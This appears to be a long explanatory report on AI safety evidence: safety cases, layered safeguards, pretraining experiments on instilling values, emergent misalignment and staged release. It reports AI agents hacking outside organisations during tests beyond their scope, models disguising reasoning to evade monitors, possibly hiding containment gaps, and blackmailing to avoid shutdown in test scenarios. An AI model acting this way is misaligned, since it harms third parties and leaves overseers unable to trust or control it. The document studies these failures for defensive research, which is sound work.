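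METR called this a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent, which wrote that attacking an outside system was beyond the intended scope, then noted that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", and proposed to continue. The agents' runs were not independent trials, and a tester who had tried each agent alone might have seen very little of this behaviour.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that the models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, and attributed the breaches to badly configured test environments. The two companies' incidents had different immediate causes, but both affected people outside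 the company whom the tests were meant to protect.

Testing a chatbot that only produces text carries little risk. Testing an agent means letting it act, so for Hugging Face's purposes, the system was already running. The risk is greatest when testers want to know the worst an agent can do, because they may have to remove its safeguards to find out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the allegations are true, the incidents were not limited to one summer's accidents. OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government website.

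OpenAI now thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Engineers can close any gap that a successful escape reveals, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence about the containment, because a model could find a gap and not report it in order to use it later.

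Tighter containment also makes tests less informative, because a more thoroughly sealed environment is less like the world in which people will use the model and may be easier to recognise as a test. Opening the environment to real systems makes the results more informative but exposes those systems to whatever the model does, and careful statistics cannot remove this trade-off.

### Arguments that combine the evidence

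Engineers in other fields have long had to approve dangerous systems without a complete proof of safety. Safety cases come from these fields, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after explosions and a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For an AI model that helps with a company's research, the main claim might be that it will not sabotage the work. The company could argue that the model cannot carry out serious sabotage, that it has no tendency to try, or that monitors would stop it in time. Tests, training records, inspections of the network and trials of the monitors would provide evidence for different parts of the argument.

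The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities. A low score would not show that such a model is harmless, so the sketches relied instead on evidence from the model's internal workings, controls that would limit what it could do, and an analysis of what its training had rewarded.

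OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies the idea to training itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds at which this would block further progress. Containment and monitoring include attempts to break the containment, records that nobody can alter, and a live monitor that can pause a run before it leads to harm.

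Monitors check the reasoning that a model writes before it acts for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI wants to keep this reasoning hidden from the automatic graders that score the model's work. A grader that punished suspicious reasoning could teach the model to write innocent reasoning while still cheating. Großmann cites studies in which training a model against such monitors encouraged it to conceal its misconduct.

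The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of the finished model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", but by November it listed them among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company had already held back its largest planned training run in August until it had more evidence of alignment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi judged that the plan would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but he was unsure it would be enough.

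A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to examine its models and safeguards. Apollo will send a team of six for four months, as Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage the model to work covertly against its developers.
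2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke such behaviour do not produce it.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model planned it, people could detect the reasoning.

These claims depend on one another. Evaluation awareness weakens the second, since a model may behave well because it recognises the attempt to provoke it. The third avoids that problem because it is based on real use, but an absence of observed attempts is weak evidence unless monitors would have noticed them. The claims therefore depend heavily on the fourth, and recent evidence weakens it. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier models to disguise its reasoning, although it could not yet do so consistently on harder problems. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the newer model evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in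 some tests.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed limit on ability. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub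 Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### How much protection the layers add

Supporters of safety cases respond to the demand for proof by arguing that several imperfect protections can together justify limited use. OpenAI relies on this principle, which engineers call defence in depth. If the model's training fails to prevent a harmful action, a monitor may catch it, and if the monitor misses it, containment may limit the damage.

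As with the missile-defence battle groups, the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of the three fails once in 100 dangerous situations, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million. But a model that has learned how its monitor and containment work might defeat all three at once. If that happens in one dangerous situation in 1,000, the combined failure rate is at least a thousand times what it would be if the failures were independent.

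Butler and Finelli considered the same question for aircraft software. Engineers had hoped to make it more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of about seven inputs in 10,000, but different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

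AI safeguards may well have more in common with each other than those programs did. A monitor is often a language model, and it may have been trained on much the same text as the model it monitors. The monitored model can also adapt to its monitor, unlike an aircraft program. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which monitoring became less reliable when agents had information that they were being observed.

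Testers also can't easily measure how often the layers fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, program versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were about a thousand times higher, or once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

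Tests and layered safeguards can be enough for uses in which a single failure does limited damage. Suppose a model has passed 3,000 realistic trials, and a company wants to use it for 200 tasks whose results its staff will check and can undo. Even if the model fails once in 1,000 tasks, about the highest rate those trials leave plausible, the company should expect only 0.2 failures, and its staff will probably notice any that occur. It does not need a proof, or even much confidence that its safeguards fail independently. For a model that can release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, 3,000 successes would be far too few, and adding safeguards would not make up for this if nobody could measure how often they fail together.

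This reasoning supports extending a model's use in small steps, however the model learned to behave well. A company could apply it to a model that learned its values in a few weeks of post-training. The case for teaching a model gradually also needs evidence that the order and timing of the lessons change what the model does in situations no tester has tried.

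## Whether early teaching changes how a model behaves

Researchers can test whether early lessons last by training two models that differ only in their pretraining text, then giving both the same post-training. If the models still behave differently, the early text had a lasting effect. Pretraining is expensive, so these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones. They also measure fairly simple behaviors, such as how often a model helps with a harmful request.

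### Good and bad labels

Aydin and colleagues, who proposed model raising, were encouraged by an experiment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), in which Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. In the method that worked best overall, a program scored every sentence of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but it learned to expect them after a "bad" label. When the researchers prompted the model with the "good" label, its text had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

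Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing this kind of feedback only for the second half or the last tenth of training, and the results were worse. Models that were supposed to avoid revealing personal details scored 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth (lower is better). An automated attacker also needed ten rounds of attempts to do as much damage to the model with feedback throughout as it did in one round to a model with late feedback.

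However, the models that started early also received more feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity. Korbak and colleagues link good behaviour to the quantity. They did not test whether the advantage would survive the kind of safety training that commercial assistants now receive after pretraining.

### Harmful text rewritten as lessons

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did include that later stage. They used models with 1.7 billion weights and 600 billion tokens of pretraining text. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages instead of deleting them. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and turned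 those conversations into articles on ethics. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

Right after pretraining, the ordinary model gave harmful completions to 44 per cent of the test prompts, and the model trained with the rewritten text did so for 11 per cent. After the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, both models complied with almost no harmful requests. From that result alone, the early teaching would have seemed to no longer matter.

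The difference returned when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. They compared several versions of the pretraining text:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
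| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on ethics added | 20.0% |

The early lessons therefore survived post-training, although their effect appeared only after further training weakened the later lessons. The paper's best result, 8.4 per cent, also depends on warning tags that the researchers inserted into harmful text during pretraining. As the model writes, a search procedure discards the half of possible continuations most likely to lead to a tag, so part of the improvement comes from filtering the model's output. But the tags worked much better when the researchers introduced them in pretraining. About 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded when the tags were added only in post-training.

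The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to respond to harmful patterns because its training text contained none. If they are right, teaching a model well has to include examples of bad behaviour and explain what is wrong with them, as in Aydin and colleagues' example of the scientist who falsified data.

### How the training text portrays AI

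Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, showing AI systems behaving well or badly in difficult situations.

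The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The scenarios were split into two sets, and the invented documents covered the situations in only one of them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

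| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent are weak evidence that a model has learned to misbehave. The scores of 9 and 6 per cent are far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 6 per cent is more impressive because the model had read no documents written for those questions.

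All the models then received the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The early text still affected their behaviour. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained early on text about well-behaved AI did so 9 per cent of the time. But the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, whereas the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training on deception and the pursuit of power might have removed much of the difference. Tice and colleagues also did not try reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading companies now use heavily.

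After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. This is evidence against the idea that models simply copy the behaviour in their training documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, we can't predict how a document will affect a model just from whether its characters behave well.

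Training on the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers could not afford to repeat each pretraining run, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### Teaching a model the reasons for its conduct

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. Anthropic thinks that explaining its reasons thoroughly is more likely to produce good values, but concedes that Claude's answers may not always live up to the document.

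*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May, supports the emphasis on reasons. The researchers wanted to reduce misconduct in invented scenarios that tempt an AI to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

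Another set of lessons looked much less like the test. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios, with misconduct at about 1 per cent. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19 per cent, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

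Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Many of the stories were about an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult everyday conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Even so, training on the documents and stories together cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent.

These effects survived a later stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three kept their advantage as scores continued to improve. But this later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the earlier training would stop a model from learning to cheat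 if its later tasks rewarded cheating.

Anthropic gave all these lessons after ordinary pretraining. The results are good evidence that explaining reasons helps, at least in the company's own tests, but they do not show that the explanations have to come early. If anything, they suggest that a fairly small amount of well-written material can help a lot even late in training.

### When the lessons should begin

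Aydin and colleagues want values in the training text from the first token because they worry that the opportunity for deep alignment may already have passed by the time post-training starts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing. They used the materials from *Safety Pretraining* and models of the same size, with 600 billion tokens of pretraining text. One model received the safety lessons from the start. Others trained on only safe text at first and received the lessons after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, and one trained on only safe text throughout.

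With ordinary text generation, models that began the lessons after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, both before and after post-training. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. Starting at the beginning was best only with the search procedure that avoids warning tags. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may first need a general grasp of language, and that the tags may work better the longer a model has had to learn what they mean. They have not tested either explanation.

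Models that started training on safety material earlier also trained on more of it in total. But more material did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone does not explain the results.

Tice and colleagues found that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI late in pretraining could be nearly as effective as doing so throughout. They gave one model these documents only in a final stage that made up about 1 per cent of pretraining, and gave another about ten times as many, spread throughout. After post-training, the first model chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time and the second 13.2 per cent, when neither had the added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. A company could therefore get most of the benefit by adding such documents when it has almost finished pretraining a model.

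These experiments support putting values into the pretraining text, but not the stronger claim that the values must come first. They also give developers a practical reason to wait, because revising a lesson and repeating the last 1 per cent of pretraining takes much less compute than starting again.

### From simple to complex text

Model raising would also put the lessons in order of difficulty. Most research on such ordering measures how well a model learns language or answers factual questions, not how it behaves. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child has heard by the early teens. Many teams in the first contest arranged their text from simple to complex. The organisers reported that this mostly brought little or no improvement over shuffled text, and that changes to the network's design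 helped more.

Later studies have found some benefits. In 2025 Yang Zhang and colleagues compared several measures of difficulty, including how easy a text is to read. Ordering the text by difficulty helped models learn faster in the early and middle parts of training. The gains lasted, reaching up to 3.5 per cent, when the researchers used ordered text as a warm-up before switching to shuffled text. In January 2026 Mohamed Elgaar and Hadi Amiri reported on models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. One of their orderings began with words that children learn early. Ordering helped the smaller models, but larger models gained less.

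The step size may explain part of this mixed record. Developers usually make it much smaller towards the end of training. If it has fallen to a hundredth of its highest value, the same error signal changes a weight only a hundredth as much. A strict order from simple to complex therefore puts the most advanced material where it has the least effect. Kairong Luo and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 when they put the highest-quality text last. This order helped substantially with a constant step size, but most of the benefit disappeared when the step size shrank as usual.

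Aydin and colleagues describe a course on honesty that ends with hard dilemmas in medicine and law. Developers who used this order might have to change how the step size shrinks during training, or mix some of the hard dilemmas into earlier lessons. No experiment has yet shown that a model learns honesty better from an ordered course than from the same texts in random order.

### Critical periods

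Some abilities in animals depend on experience at a particular age. A kitten that cannot see through one eye during its first months may never see properly with that eye, even if the eye is healthy. If networks had a similar period for learning values, developers would have a strong reason to teach those values early.

In a 2019 paper, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for critical periods in image-recognition networks. They trained a network on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones for as long as a normal network would need. The network recovered if the blur ended early, but if it lasted beyond the first few dozen passes through the pictures, the damage was permanent and the final error rate could be about three times normal.

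When the researchers instead turned the early pictures upside down or mixed up their labels, the network recovered fully after they switched to normal pictures and labels. Blur removes the fine detail from which a network learns its most basic features, while upside-down pictures still contain that detail. Judging an action to be wrong seems more like attaching a label than detecting an edge, so this experiment gives little reason to expect a critical period for values.

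Research on language models also provides evidence against a fixed early window for learning. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, unlike many people, did not become worse at learning a second language when they started it later. But the models tended to forget their first language more readily than people do once training on it stopped. To make them behave more like people, the researchers had to add a mechanism that protected what the models had already learned.

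Very long pretraining may still make later teaching harder. Jacob Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that a model with a billion weights did about 2 per cent worse after post-training when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The longer-trained network had become more sensitive to changes in its weights, so post-training damaged more of its existing abilities. The decline in ability was gradual, and the study did not test values.

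### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Early lessons are useful only if later training doesn't undo them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily later training can change a model's general conduct. They trained GPT-4o, which had already been through OpenAI's safety training, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Yet the model began to give disturbing answers on unrelated subjects, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

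In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. The model in the original experiment had apparently learned something from the secrecy about what kind of assistant would write such code, and applied it elsewhere.

Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents about well-behaved AI would protect a model from this effect, and found they did not. So an early lesson that survives ordinary post-training and further harmless training may still fail when later examples conflict with it.

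### The return towards pretraining

Jiaming Ji and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), where what models learned in later training was easily disturbed. They compared a model's training to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the softer spring more. In their theory, a larger body of training text acts like a stiffer spring. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and post-training a hundred million, further training should disturb what the model learned in post-training about 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The theory relies on a simplified picture of a model, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

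Experiments tested the idea on models with up to 13 billion weights. In one, models learned to write positive film reviews and were then trained on negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive examples lost their positive tone fastest at first, then levelled off near where they had been after pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. None of the models drifted back on its own, since weights change only through training.

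Both findings fit the persona selection model, in which post-training makes one of a pretrained model's many characters much more likely. The others remain available, and a little further training can change the odds. Suppose post-training has made a helpful character a million times as likely as a malicious one, and the malicious one is ten times as likely to produce each example of secretly insecure code. By Bayes' rule, six examples make the two equally likely. In real training, each example shifts the odds much less, but Betley and colleagues used 6,000.

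On this account, further training on unrelated material, such as mathematics, weakens the preference that post-training created, so the model moves back towards what was most common in pretraining. Further training on examples that suggest a villain moves the model towards a villain, even if villains were not the most common characters in the pretraining text. In both experiments, post-training has changed which behaviour the model favours without removing the alternatives.

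Ji and colleagues' result supports including examples of good conduct in the pretraining text, because a model that later lost some of its post-training would then revert to better behaviour. This is close to what Maini and colleagues observed after the mathematics training. But in the theory, how strongly a model reverts depends on how much text it was trained on, not on whether that text came first. If a few early lessons were followed by a trillion tokens of ordinary web text, the model would revert less strongly to the lessons than to the web text.

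Betley and colleagues' result shows the limit of this protection. A model that can represent a malicious character can be pushed into acting like one, whatever it read first. Developers might try to prevent this by removing every such character from the pretraining text, but the model that Maini and colleagues trained on only the safest text was easier to misuse. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had become misaligned in this way. To make such a repair, the developer must first notice the change and still have control of the model.

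### Changed behaviour and changed values

People who try to give a model good values want those values to guide it in every situation, but a test measures its behavior only in the situations someone chose. A model can do well on the test and still behave badly elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training drew on broader lessons.

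Good behaviour in situations unlike the lessons is therefore better evidence of changed values than a high score on similar ones. The advice conversations provide some of this evidence, because the user faced the dilemma in the lessons and the AI faced it in the test. Tice and colleagues' questions about situations that their documents did not cover also provide some. But a model answers those questions only by picking one of two written answers, and it may pick the right one yet act differently when it has tools and a long task. A capable model may also recognise an invented scenario as a test.

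Kutasov and colleagues found signs that the effects of their teaching depended partly on the name Claude. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged other researchers' work more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". If the values belonged to the model as a whole, neither change should matter much.

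Sam and colleagues found that a simple classifier using a model's internal activations could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly if the model had started its safety lessons earlier, especially if those lessons included warning tags. This shows that the early lessons changed how the models represent harm, but not that they made the models more likely to avoid it, since a model could recognise harmful text perfectly and still write it.

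Even a real change in values would leave some risk. Drechsler and Plump point out that training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it will occur, whereas a formal rule can exclude the behaviour completely within the system the rule describes.

### Testing model raising as a whole

No published experiment appears to have tested all the elements of model raising together. Maini and colleagues came closest to its moral lessons, and some of their rewritten pages were conversations between a parent and a child. But they did not retell all the pretraining text as one narrator's experience or teach their model everything in order of difficulty.

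*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to answer as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The training material had about 343 replies for each of six beliefs, such as being lovable, and the replies gave immediate reactions to everyday situations. The models could pick up the underlying belief as well as the reactions, which makes it more plausible that a narrator's first-person reactions could teach values. But the experiment gave existing models a small amount of extra training, so it provides little evidence about a narrator who is present from the start of training.

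A full test of model raising would take a lot of computing, because trying every combination of its five elements would require 2⁵, or 32, models. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. At the same size, 32 models would take about 640,000 chip-hours, not counting the rewriting of hundreds of billions of tokens.

A smaller experiment could still answer the main question. Researchers could train one model on the full narrated and ordered text. They could train a second on ordinary text and add the same moral lessons, in the same quantity, near the end of pretraining. Both would then receive the same post-training, followed by further training on mathematics and on insecure code. If the second model behaved as well as the first in unfamiliar situations, the narrated and ordered text would have had no advantage over adding the lessons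 late.

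## Whether gradual steps leave time to correct mistakes

Gradual teaching works only if people notice mistakes while they can still correct them. Developers can look for mistakes by examining the model at many points during training and by widening access to it in steps. Either method can fail if the model changes faster than people learn about it.

### A skill that forms in a short stretch of training

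If a news story introduces Ada Okafor and later mentions "Ada" again, a language model should expect "Okafor" to come next, even if it never saw the name in training. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic linked this skill to attention heads that they called induction heads. An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer:

1. At each word, the earlier head adds a record of the word before it. The values at "Okafor" then show that it followed "Ada".
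2. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head looks for a word that followed "Ada", finds "Okafor" and makes it a more likely next word.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its error on the 500th token of a passage with its error on the 50th. Barez and colleagues report that this measure changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the induction heads formed. The overall error showed only a small bump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design so that one layer could carry out both steps, one-layer models learned a skill they otherwise never learn, and deeper models learned it sooner. This is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement.

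The overall error averages over many skills, so it doesn't show when a model suddenly learns one of them. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each suddenly but at a different time, and each accounts for a thousandth of the total fall in error. A graph of the overall error will look like a smooth slope.

Some apparent jumps come from how answers are scored, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each one right with probability p. The success rate is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the success rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent and then to 60 per cent. A teacher would see the improvement coming by tracking p, but not by counting only complete answers. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some reported jumps, but note that others also appear in measures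 without such a threshold.

These findings make it hard to decide how often to inspect a model. A pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens is 4,000 times as long as the stretch in which the induction heads formed. A developer who inspected the model 100 times, at equal intervals, would leave gaps 40 times as long as that stretch. If the developer keeps a copy from each inspection, it can go back to the last acceptable one. This works well in pretraining, when the model only predicts text, but a model that gains a dangerous skill during reinforcement learning may use it before the next inspection.

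### Predicting a change before it happens

A teacher would have more time to react if researchers could forecast new abilities. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a particular task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models. They measured how this effect depends on the amount of extra training, and used the pattern to predict whether larger models would have the ability without extra training. The method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the weaker ones. It requires researchers to know which ability to look for and to have examples of the task.

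Forecasting can also help with rare failures. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues took a small sample of queries and looked at those most likely to produce harmful behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The highest probabilities followed a regular pattern as the sample grew, which let them estimate the risk for samples up to about a thousand times larger. This partly answers Butler and Finelli's concern that the rarest faults never show up in tests. But the estimate assumes that the pattern continues, and a model that behaves well until it sees a hidden trigger might not follow it.

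Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained models several times from different random starting weights and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training. A developer could therefore use one run to decide when to inspect the next, although some runs differed substantially from the rest.

Changes inside a network sometimes come before changes in its behaviour. In the network that learned modular addition, the circuit for the general method grew gradually while the network still failed on new sums. Researchers have since found similar early signs in language models, such as attention patterns that formed before the models improved at grammar.

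But researchers nearly always find these signs by studying the finished mechanism and then searching for it in saved copies from earlier in training, so they already know what to look for. Barez and colleagues say that no one can rely on such signs until they pass tests on changes that have not yet happened.

### Inspecting a model as it develops

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structures form during training. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues made a case for it in 2025, arguing that safety research needs to explain how patterns in the training data produce these structures. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs.

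One tool of this research is the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the range of good weights shrinks as the allowed error falls. Suppose a network has a single weight, w. If its error is w², the error stays below a limit ε as long as w is within ε^(1/2) of zero. If its error is w⁴, the distance is ε^(1/4). With ε at 0.0001, these distances are 0.01 and 0.1. The coefficients are the exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, so a lower coefficient means that the weights can change more before the error reaches the limit.

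Researchers have found that the coefficient changes at about the same time as known structures form. In 2025 George Wang and colleagues tracked a version of it for each attention head in a two-layer language model. The coefficient followed different curves for heads with different functions, and these curves led the researchers to a previously undescribed circuit for common word patterns. This is promising for a teacher who does not know what may go wrong, because the researchers did not have to say in advance what kinds of head they expected. But the method takes a lot of computation, and researchers have used it only on very small models. Nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a change before it occurred.

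Barez and colleagues outline how a check of this kind might work during training:

1. Measure something relevant, such as a dangerous ability or the growth of a known circuit, in each saved copy of the model.
2. Decide beforehand what range is acceptable and what to do if the model leaves it.
3. If that happens, change the training data or design, or return to an earlier copy.
4. Check afterwards that the change worked and that the problem does not come back.

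They know of no published system that does all of this at scale. One obstacle is that a network's representations change during training. A classifier that recognises a concept in one saved copy may do worse on a later copy, and different attention heads may take over the same task. The teacher would need to keep checking that its measuring tools still work, as well as checking the network.

Some of the steps already work when developers train a finished model further. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. During further training, shifts along these directions closely matched changes in the model's character. The researchers could also check training examples beforehand for material likely to produce an unwanted trait. A teacher could use this check to reject a bad lesson before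 giving it, but only if someone had already named the trait.

The order of the lessons might also make inspection easier. Bruijns and colleagues reported in 2026 that when a model learned one task before another, the two tasks ended up in circuits that researchers could separate. Later training could then make the model refuse one task more selectively. If this also holds in large models, it would be a reason to teach in stages whether or not early values last.

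### Learning from limited use

Staged release means giving a system more users, tools or freedom in steps, with each step depending on how the last one went. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it released in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. In a 2023 essay on its plans for AGI, the company argued that society should adapt to AI gradually. It also argued that developers learn best from a rapid cycle of use and correction, because they cannot foresee everything people will do with a model and mistakes do less harm while models are weak. OpenAI conceded that the balance between the benefits and risks of release might shift as models became more powerful, and that it might then have to change its approach.

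This resembles the way Parnas thought ordinary software becomes reliable. It works best if the early users are typical of the later ones. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A trial with 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. After general release, a billion conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases. The developer would then learn of the fault quickly, but only after it had affected many people.

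GPT-6 Astra is an example of the staged release of a model with dangerous abilities. In August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

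OpenAI then planned to release the model broadly but to let only a small group of testers use its full cyber abilities, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* reports that OpenAI had also improved its monitoring of long sequences of actions and was developing a way to shut agents down automatically. The company acknowledged that the safeguards might sometimes block legitimate work.

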